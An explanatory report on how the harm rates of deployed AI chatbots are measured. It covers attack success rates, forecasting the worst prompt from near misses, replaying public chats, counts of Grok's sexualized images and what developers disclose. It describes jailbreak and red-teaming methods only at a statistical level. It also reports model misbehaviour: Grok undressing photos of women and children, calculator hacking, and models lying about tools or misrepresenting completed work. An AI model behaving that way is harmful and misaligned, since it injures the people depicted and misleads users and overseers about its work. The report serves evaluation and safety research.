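*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) traces several misleading comparisons to differences in what counts as a success. In one comparison on a Llama 2 model, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack method and 31% for a rival. Their method collected 392 answers to each request and used the one that looked most harmful, while the rival method collected only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers 98% of the time.

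Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each request, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model.

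Some of the 160 requests were also not very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten supposedly sought answers that would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

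Differences between graders can change which model looks safer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026) applied eight automatic graders to the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but their disagreements on the other 112 produced very different attack success rates.

| Grader | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
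| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| One human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The HarmBench classifier missed most of Llama-3's successes, nearly all of them answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool has no misinformation category, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. One of the researchers served as the annotator, and those labels show little difference between the models. The researchers treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

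The rate also depends on the cutoff for success. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Readers often cannot tell which definition of harm a published figure uses. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed one from earlier work or let the grader decide what counted as harmful.

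### Forecasting the worst prompt from near misses

An attack success rate discards useful information even when the definitions are sound. If each prompt gets one attempt and the model refuses, the attack counts as a failure whether the prompt's elicitation probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion. Failed attacks with probabilities near 1 in 100 are a much stronger warning than those near 1 in a trillion. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast the highest elicitation probability among far more prompts than they test.

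Their method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts at random from the same distribution as the prompts expected in deployment, and measure each one's elicitation probability p. Repeated sampling works but is expensive, so importance sampling could help here.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 100%.
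3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 prompts, about 1 prompt in 1,000 should score as high as the highest, and about 1 in 100 as high as the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds.

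At that score S is 1/n, so log S is −log n. Solving for the score gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The corresponding probability, e^(−e^(−Q(n))), is the forecast for the worst of n prompts, although the actual worst prompt will vary by chance.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of them, named after Emil Gumbel, log S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect this pattern from language models, but their main evidence is how well the forecasts work.

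In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 adversarial prompts drawn at random from its log. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000. The scores at these two thresholds are −2.63 and −2.22. The line through the two points has slope a = −5.68 and intercept b = −19.5.

| Share of prompts | One prompt in | Elicitation probability at which the group starts |
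|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| Top 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Between the first two rows of the table, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the straight line assumes it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in n. If the model receives 100,000 such prompts a week, the worst of them would have a roughly 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer. Someone who found that prompt and sent it 100 times would have a more than 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

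Extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors in the measured values. If the top 0.1% started at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a tenfold drop, the forecast for the top 0.001% would fall about fiftyfold, from 1.7% to about 1 in 3,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had built them.

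The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The method underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for an alternative that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

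Each of these probabilities is the chance that the model would write one particular sentence containing the harmful information, which the researchers calculated to avoid generating huge numbers of answers. A model that readily helped might phrase its answer in thousands of other ways and almost never write that sentence, so the probabilities don't measure how likely a model is to give useful help. The results therefore show that the extrapolation can work, but not how dangerous the models were.

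A second proxy measured the probability of the key word in that sentence once the model had written the words before it. This corresponds to an attack in which someone writes the start of the model's answer. The researchers used the proxy to forecast how often prompts would pass a threshold, such as a 50% chance of producing the key word, when such prompts were too rare to expect in the test. The forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more for the bell-curve method.

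In a smaller test that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere in each answer. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether that prompt's probability of producing the key word would exceed 50%. This test counts an answer however it is worded, but it could also count a warning that contains the key word.

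The method also did well on some non-adversarial prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant. The researchers then measured how likely each set was to make the same model choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from its behavior when it can act freely.

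In all these tests, the simulated deployment had at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of prompts would take only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But the ten highest of 1,000 scores cover a single factor of ten in rarity, and a forecast for a billion prompts would extend the line over another six factors of ten. The two versions of the invented case, which differ in that one measurement, would give forecasts of about 45% and about 2% for one prompt in a billion.

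The prompts for the test and the simulated deployment also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers never adjusted their prompts to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues split their data in the same way, using estimates for one set of harmful questions to predict the worst of another. Their predictions were reliable, but they used 30% of the questions to predict the other 70%, which required little extrapolation.

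The need for a common source limits what red-teaming can forecast. In the hypothetical case, the developer drew the 1,000 prompts from its log, so n is a number of real adversarial messages. If red-teamers had instead spent a month refining 1,000 attacks, the top 0.1% of their prompts would not correspond to any known share of traffic. The developer could use the line to forecast what the same team might achieve with 100,000 such prompts, but not what users would send next week.

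### When the forecast is too high and when it is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the errors in these forecasts come from. They identify three main sources when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds.

The noise term usually pushes the forecast up. The standard procedure treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but the highest score varies from sample to sample, and its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800. The second-highest score has a similar but smaller error. The top scores therefore look too high for their assumed rarity, and the fitted line is too steep.

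This bias can be substantial even when the true relationship is a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated its size for a line through ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the test. In the invented case, where the correct forecast is 1.7%, the average forecast score would correspond to about 5.9%. This is consistent with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which were too high about twice as often as too low. A different rule for assigning rarities can remove the average bias, but the random scatter remains.

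The curvature term can be positive or negative. The forecast is too high if the scores of rarer prompts rise more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they rise faster.

The third term always makes the forecast too low. It arises when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. Suppose that 1 in 20,000 of the adversarial prompts in the invented case uses a trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the developer would forecast 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts. But those 100,000 would almost certainly include the trick, with about five examples on average, so the actual worst case would be 50%. This error could be present even if the ten highest test scores lay exactly on the line.

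Real prompts seem to produce this kind of underestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

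The prompts probably explain the contrast with the earlier results. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts for a substance from the same instructions, so a small sample was likely to resemble the rest. Real users write about many subjects in many styles, so a small sample can easily miss a dangerous kind of prompt. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but the WildChat result is the more relevant warning for deployment, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

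Fitting a better curve would not solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can forecast the rare ones. They propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error.

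One test of this used a small model that had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the highest chance of a leak. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training, which changed the model very little, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

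Both experiments used examples of the rare, dangerous prompts in training, so they do not show that the method would help against unforeseen kinds of attack. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful, for example if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model and found no leaks after training, but they recommend testing trained models with measures not used in training.

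### What a successful or failed attack proves

One confirmed red-team success shows that a failure is possible, without any assumption about traffic. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". If the red team tests the finished product, a success also shows that the attack gets past the filters.

Specialists can then judge how serious the harmful answer is. They need to check whether its instructions would work, because a model can comply with a request and still give wrong or useless instructions. Wan and colleagues found that even a careful annotator's judgment depends on expertise. A programmer can tell whether a piece of code would work but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

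A red team can also measure a conditional rate, which is the share of harmful answers for a given set of attacks, number of attempts and grader. A developer who keeps all three fixed can compare two versions of a model on those attacks. The harm rate in real use may still change differently between versions, as OpenAI found with its Challenging Prompts.

Red-teaming can show that a harmful output is possible and how severe it is, but not how often it will occur in deployment. Jones and colleagues note that an automated search for bad prompts can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice and miss others that will occur.

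Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. Kaur shows that their value as evidence depends on how differently the attack performs against safe and unsafe models. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. A failure would then divide the odds that the tested model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign would still break the unsafe model 90% of the time but would break the safe one 85% of the time, a failure would lower those odds by only a third.

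A developer can estimate how often a red-teaming campaign finds harmful behavior that is present by running the campaign against a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the result of this test. Without that result, readers can't tell whether a red team failed to elicit harmful outputs because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak.

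Counting failed attempts can also overstate the evidence that a model is safe. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests. An independent repetition would need to start over with a different expert or, for an automated attack, a new random seed. Even then, experts who share the same ideas might all miss an attack that a user later finds.

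## What can outsiders measure?

Anyone who can use a model can red-team it, but normally only its developer can randomly sample users' prompts. Academics, journalists and regulators therefore don't know the prompt distribution and need a substitute to estimate a harm rate. A collection of old public chats is the substitute with the most evidence behind it.

### Replaying public chats

WildChat contains 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to let their chats be released without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested whether replaying these chats with newer models would reproduce the rates of misbehavior in the company's private traffic.

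The researchers drew about 100,000 of the conversations at random and had five models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply. A GPT-5 grader checked the replies for 19 categories of misbehavior, mostly the same as in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. They then compared the results with each model's rates in real use, which they had estimated from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

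The WildChat forecast was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate in 95% of cases. If an outsider used this method and forecast 10 bad replies per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 110 per 100,000.

Typical errors were much smaller. Williams and colleagues report the same test for only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for replays of recent private chats. The averages in Sheahan and Carroll's post are higher because they also cover o3 and GPT-5.

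Forecasts this rough can separate common failures from rare ones, but they are less useful for comparing models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The replays also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate. Old chats can reveal a new failure like this one because the new model writes the reply.

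The method did worst in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report that errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across the misalignment categories, most of which are the same six, unless they calculated the two averages differently. A few very large errors may account for much of the 37-fold difference. Larger errors in these six categories are plausible in any case, because WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

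Sample size is another limit, since 100,000 replays reliably reveal only failures that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

### Grading without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders read a model's full reasoning when they look for deception and similar misbehavior, but outsiders usually can't see that reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with the reasoning hidden, leaving the grader only the final replies and the record of tool use. Across the five models, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. Across the three models that Williams and colleagues cover, it rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that was not statistically significant.

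The loss was larger than these averages in at least one category. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents doubtful information as certain, since the doubt may appear only in the reasoning.

### A test by the developer, on its own models

OpenAI supplied the models, the graders and the private rates in this test, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. WildChat's conversations came from people using OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the data predict other companies' models as well. Both the replays and the real traffic went through OpenAI's full set of safeguards. An outsider who uses a model through a developer's API may get different filters and standing instructions, which could add an error that the test did not measure.

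Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on other companies' models. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either one predicts behavior in real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may largely reflect ordinary failures, such as invented facts, rather than the rare serious ones that Petri targets. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

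### Counting images that anyone can see

Outsiders can examine a model's outputs directly, without the logs, when those outputs are public. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, people began using it on a large scale to edit photos of women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis.

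The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The center, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made in 11 days. According to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualized, and 101 of them probably showed children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,338 that probably show children.

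If the sample was random, chance adds little uncertainty to the main figure. The 95% interval for the share is 64.3% to 65.6%, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, and its interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is near the middle of the interval, so the true number could be lower.

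The definition of a sexualized image affects the estimate much more than chance does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition in full. The center counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. A picture of an adult at the beach in a swimsuit would therefore count even if she had asked Grok for it herself, and an image of a child in swimwear would count whether or not it was illegal.

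Two other groups analyzed Grok's images independently. For the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to look for people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis.

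| Estimate | Period | Images analyzed | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from December 29 | 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

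With samples this large, chance could explain less than one percentage point of the 24-point gap between the first two estimates. Much of the gap comes from which people they count. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives the center's figure for women alone as almost 2 million. That is close to Conger and colleagues' estimate for women of at least 1.8 million out of 4.4 million images over nine days.

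The two estimates agree less on children. Bouchaud manually checked the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The center's share was 0.5%, more than three times as high. The periods and definitions differ, but grading errors could also matter at such a low rate. Engadget advises some caution because the center used an AI tool to classify the images. If the tool wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the images that did not belong in this category, those errors would make up about 20 of the center's 101 cases. A spokesperson for the center, quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, described the sample as "manually reviewed". That review would have removed such false alarms if people checked every flagged image.

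### What the image counts leave out

The center did not analyze the users' requests or the original photos. The Independent reports that the center could not tell which images were edits of real photos, which of those photos were already sexual, or whether the people shown had consented. Belanger (2026) says in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* that the total may be inflated for this reason. She also writes that perhaps millions of people were harmed, but the data can't establish this because users could make many images of the same person and some images may not show a real person.

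The shares also don't measure how often Grok refused requests. A refused request leaves no image, so the sampled images would look the same whether Grok refused one request in ten or nine in ten. The researchers measured a system-level rate per published image, which can't be compared directly with a chatbot's rate per message.

Much of the growth in harm came from increased use. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a bikini picture of himself on December 31, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with his post. This 14-fold increase is in total images and doesn't account for any change in the share that were sexualized.

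AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell quickly, from about half to less than 10% by January 13–14, and suggests that X had added safeguards. But X had also restricted image generation to paying subscribers on January 9. Verified users made 22% of the images before that change and virtually all of them afterward, so the mix of prompts may have changed too. The public images don't show how much of the fall came from safeguards and how much from different prompts.

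### Why this worked for Grok and not for private chats

Researchers could both sample and count Grok's outputs on X, which private chatbots don't allow. AI Forensics points out that these outputs were public by default, so anyone able to collect posts could sample them without asking users or xAI. Conger and colleagues got their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Researchers need a total to estimate the number of sexualized images from their share of a sample.

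Neither condition held for Grok's own website and app, where people could still make sexual images in private after X had restricted the public account. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This shows that people could make such content there, but it can't be used to estimate how often they did, because the brief doesn't describe the conversations as a random sample.

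A sample of public posts can also be far from random. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers about 1,600 requests to Grok from a single hour on January 7, 2026. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexualized. CIR had to search by keyword because its access to X's data was limited, and a search for words associated with abuse will mostly return abusive requests. CIR acknowledges this selection bias and calls its findings indicative.

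A platform can also block access to public data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organization, AlgorithmWatch, into such images. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the center published its estimate.

### What donated chats can show

Researchers can study private chats by asking users to donate their conversations. WildChat collected conversations this way, but its users chatted through a special website and knew from the start that others might read what they wrote. Researchers could instead ask people to export their existing history from an ordinary chatbot. This would capture the real product, with its current filters and tools, without any need for simulation.

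The main problem with donated messages is that they depend on who donates and what they leave out. Suppose 10,000 users of the invented assistant each donate a week's messages, about 200,000 in total, but nobody who sends adversarial messages takes part. The harm rate among people like the donors is 1.1 per million, about half the true rate of 2.1. Donations could also make the estimate too high, because people harmed by a chatbot may be especially keen to donate.

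Without an assumption about the people who didn't donate, even a large set of donated messages sets no useful upper limit on the overall rate. If 1% of all messages were donated and contained no harm, the harm rate in the other 99% could still be anything. The donations do set a lower limit, since every confirmed harmful answer in them really occurred.

Rare harms would seldom appear even among 200,000 donated messages. Donations are better suited to studying common behavior, such as excessive flattery, and harms that build up over a long conversation, which researchers can miss when they replay only single replies.

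### What test accounts can show

Researchers can also open accounts and pose as users to test the finished product, including settings for particular groups. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by a nonprofit that reviews media for families, reports that safety measures failed even with Grok's Kids Mode switched on. In long conversations, a character meant for teenagers gave access to sexual role-play intended for adults. Few adults who donate their chats would have triggered this failure.

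Like red-teaming, such a test proves that a failure is possible. Testers can repeat each prompt to estimate its elicitation probability with the safeguards in place, but they won't know what share of real messages resemble that prompt. On January 9, CIR's analysts found two ways around Grok's restrictions on sexual images of children in 15 minutes. This shows how easily a determined user could get around the restrictions, but it doesn't measure how many users did.

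Outsiders can estimate how often some kinds of conversation produce harmful answers without seeing private chats, because developers sometimes publish how common those conversations are. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If test accounts sent realistic messages of this kind and received harmful answers 5% of the time (an invented figure), such conversations would add about 5 harmful answers per million ChatGPT messages. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on how closely the test messages matched what distressed people really write.

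### Why incident counts give no rate

Incident databases, such as the one the OECD runs, collect reports of harm that has already happened, often from the news. One OECD entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers around 3 million images. An entry about one harmful answer to one person would also count as one incident, so the number of entries doesn't measure the amount of harm.

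This entry also overstates the researchers' findings. Its summary, labeled as AI-generated, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although the center could not assess consent. Anyone who used the database to count non-consensual images would repeat the mistake.

Even with accurate entries that each cover one harmful output, the expected number of recorded incidents would be

incidents = n · r · q,

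where n is the number of messages, r is the harm rate and q is the chance that a harmful output ends up in the database. An incident count alone reveals none of the three. Suppose one assistant has 20 recorded incidents in a year and a rival has five. If the first answers 1 billion messages a week and the rival 50 million, the rival has five times as many incidents per message. It could still be the safer product if journalists watch it more closely, because its q would then be higher.

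If the number of messages, n, is known, verified incidents set a lower limit on the harm rate. For the invented assistant, 20 incidents among 52 billion messages a year would mean a rate of at least about 0.4 per billion. The assistant's true rate is more than 5,000 times higher. An empty database sets no upper limit, because q, the chance that a harmful output is recorded, could be close to zero, especially for private chats.

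Incident reports are more useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure. They can describe what happened to a victim after the conversation ended, which neither a replay nor a test account can show. Researchers can then write test prompts for a newly reported kind of harm or look for it in donated chats.

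## What do companies and laws disclose today?

Outsiders who can't sample private chats depend on what developers publish. Developers publish many safety figures, but few are harm rates. Most either count the developer's enforcement actions or score a model on prompts chosen for their difficulty.

### Counts of enforcement

OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's safety documents, refers readers to separate transparency reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many reports it sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual abuse material.

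Like platforms' removal counts, the number of reports a company makes of child sexual abuse material depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. US law requires online services to report such material when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. A company that scans every upload will therefore report more than one that scans none. A report may also concern an image that a user uploaded rather than the model's output.

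Stricter safeguards can also raise the number of blocked requests without any increase in attacks. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI attributes this to a more conservative approach and acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users. Someone who saw only the number of blocked requests might think that attacks had increased tenfold.

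Counts of banned accounts depend on the company's threshold for a ban. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that its thresholds and practices differ between products and will change over time. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant doubles its team of reviewers, and the number of persistent adversarial users it bans rises from 40 one month to 80 the next. The count doubles even if the number of such users stays the same. If the bans work, the harm rate falls while the count rises.

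### Scores on difficult prompts

System cards usually devote most of their space to tests on difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on conversations where the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version gave an acceptable answer 27.3% of the time, and the October version did so 92.6% of the time.

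OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns in the addendum that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The results therefore don't show that ChatGPT failed nearly three-quarters of such users in August.

Choosing cases in this way also favors the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of sensitive conversations, but on different ones. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, although the two are equally safe.

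The jailbreak tests in the Astra card have a similar bias. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks that sought high-risk biological help, and Astra refused 97.3%. Other models wrote these attacks specifically to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do badly and says the results don't represent real traffic. Astra's score is still evidence of progress, especially since half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. But the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much less often Astra gives such help to real users.

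Scores on difficult prompts can change even when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 86.8% on hate. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July, GPT-5.5 scores 100%. By then OpenAI had merged the tests for hate and harassment, and it notes that it always tests the latest version of each older model.

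A worse test score doesn't necessarily mean more harm in real use. In August 2026 OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately difficult users. The model gave unacceptable answers 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. The company published the test scores to three decimal places but gave no figures for the trial with real users, which would have been more useful for estimating a harm rate.

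Most of these tests also leave out the product's other safeguards. In one exception, SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards active. According to OpenAI, this version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. These results cover the whole system, but only for SecureBio's own requests.

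### Rates that describe users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people bring mental health crises to ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. It also published figures for psychosis, mania and emotional attachment.

The corresponding estimate for messages is 0.05%. OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but its count of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The two figures therefore can't be used to work out how many messages an affected user sends.

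Grading errors may account for much of the smallest figure, the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its measurements to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate it estimated for these messages. It notes that even a very accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the flagged messages were false alarms or give margins of error, but it warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change.

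On how often ChatGPT answered badly, OpenAI published only relative improvements, which it measured in three ways.

| Subject | Unacceptable answers on difficult prompts | Reduction on difficult prompts | Reduction in real traffic | Reduction according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% before, 8% after | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% before, 9% after | 61% | 65% | 52% |
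| Emotional reliance | 50% before, 3% after | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

The first two reductions are for the October model relative to the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, on a separate set of difficult conversations. The reduction in real traffic for suicide and self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time. The clinicians agreed on which answers were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

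The reduction in real traffic is the most relevant of the three, but it can't be converted into a harm rate without knowing the rate before the update. Suppose 20% of ChatGPT's answers to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts were unacceptable before the update. A 65% reduction would leave 7%. Since such messages make up 0.05% of the total, they would account for 35 unacceptable answers per million messages. If only 2% of the answers had been unacceptable at first, the same reduction would leave 3.5 per million, and OpenAI's announcement is compatible with either figure.

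### Rates that describe the model's answers

OpenAI has come closer to publishing a harm rate in three system cards from 2026. Each card includes forecasts of how often the new model's answers would break the company's rules in ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI made these forecasts by replaying past conversations. All three cards give a figure for harassment.

| Model | Source of the replayed conversations | Forecast harassment violations per 100,000 answers |
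|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 8.6 |

OpenAI's own comparison suggests that nearly all of the apparent fall in harassment, from 0.056% with GPT-5.5 to 0.0086% with GPT-5.6, came from changes in the company's measurement procedure or in the conversations it replayed. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replayed the same kind of traffic with both models and found significant changes in only two categories. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and unacceptable answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. A test sensitive enough to detect those changes would easily have detected such a large fall in harassment, so GPT-5.5's harassment rate under the new procedure must have been close to GPT-5.6's.

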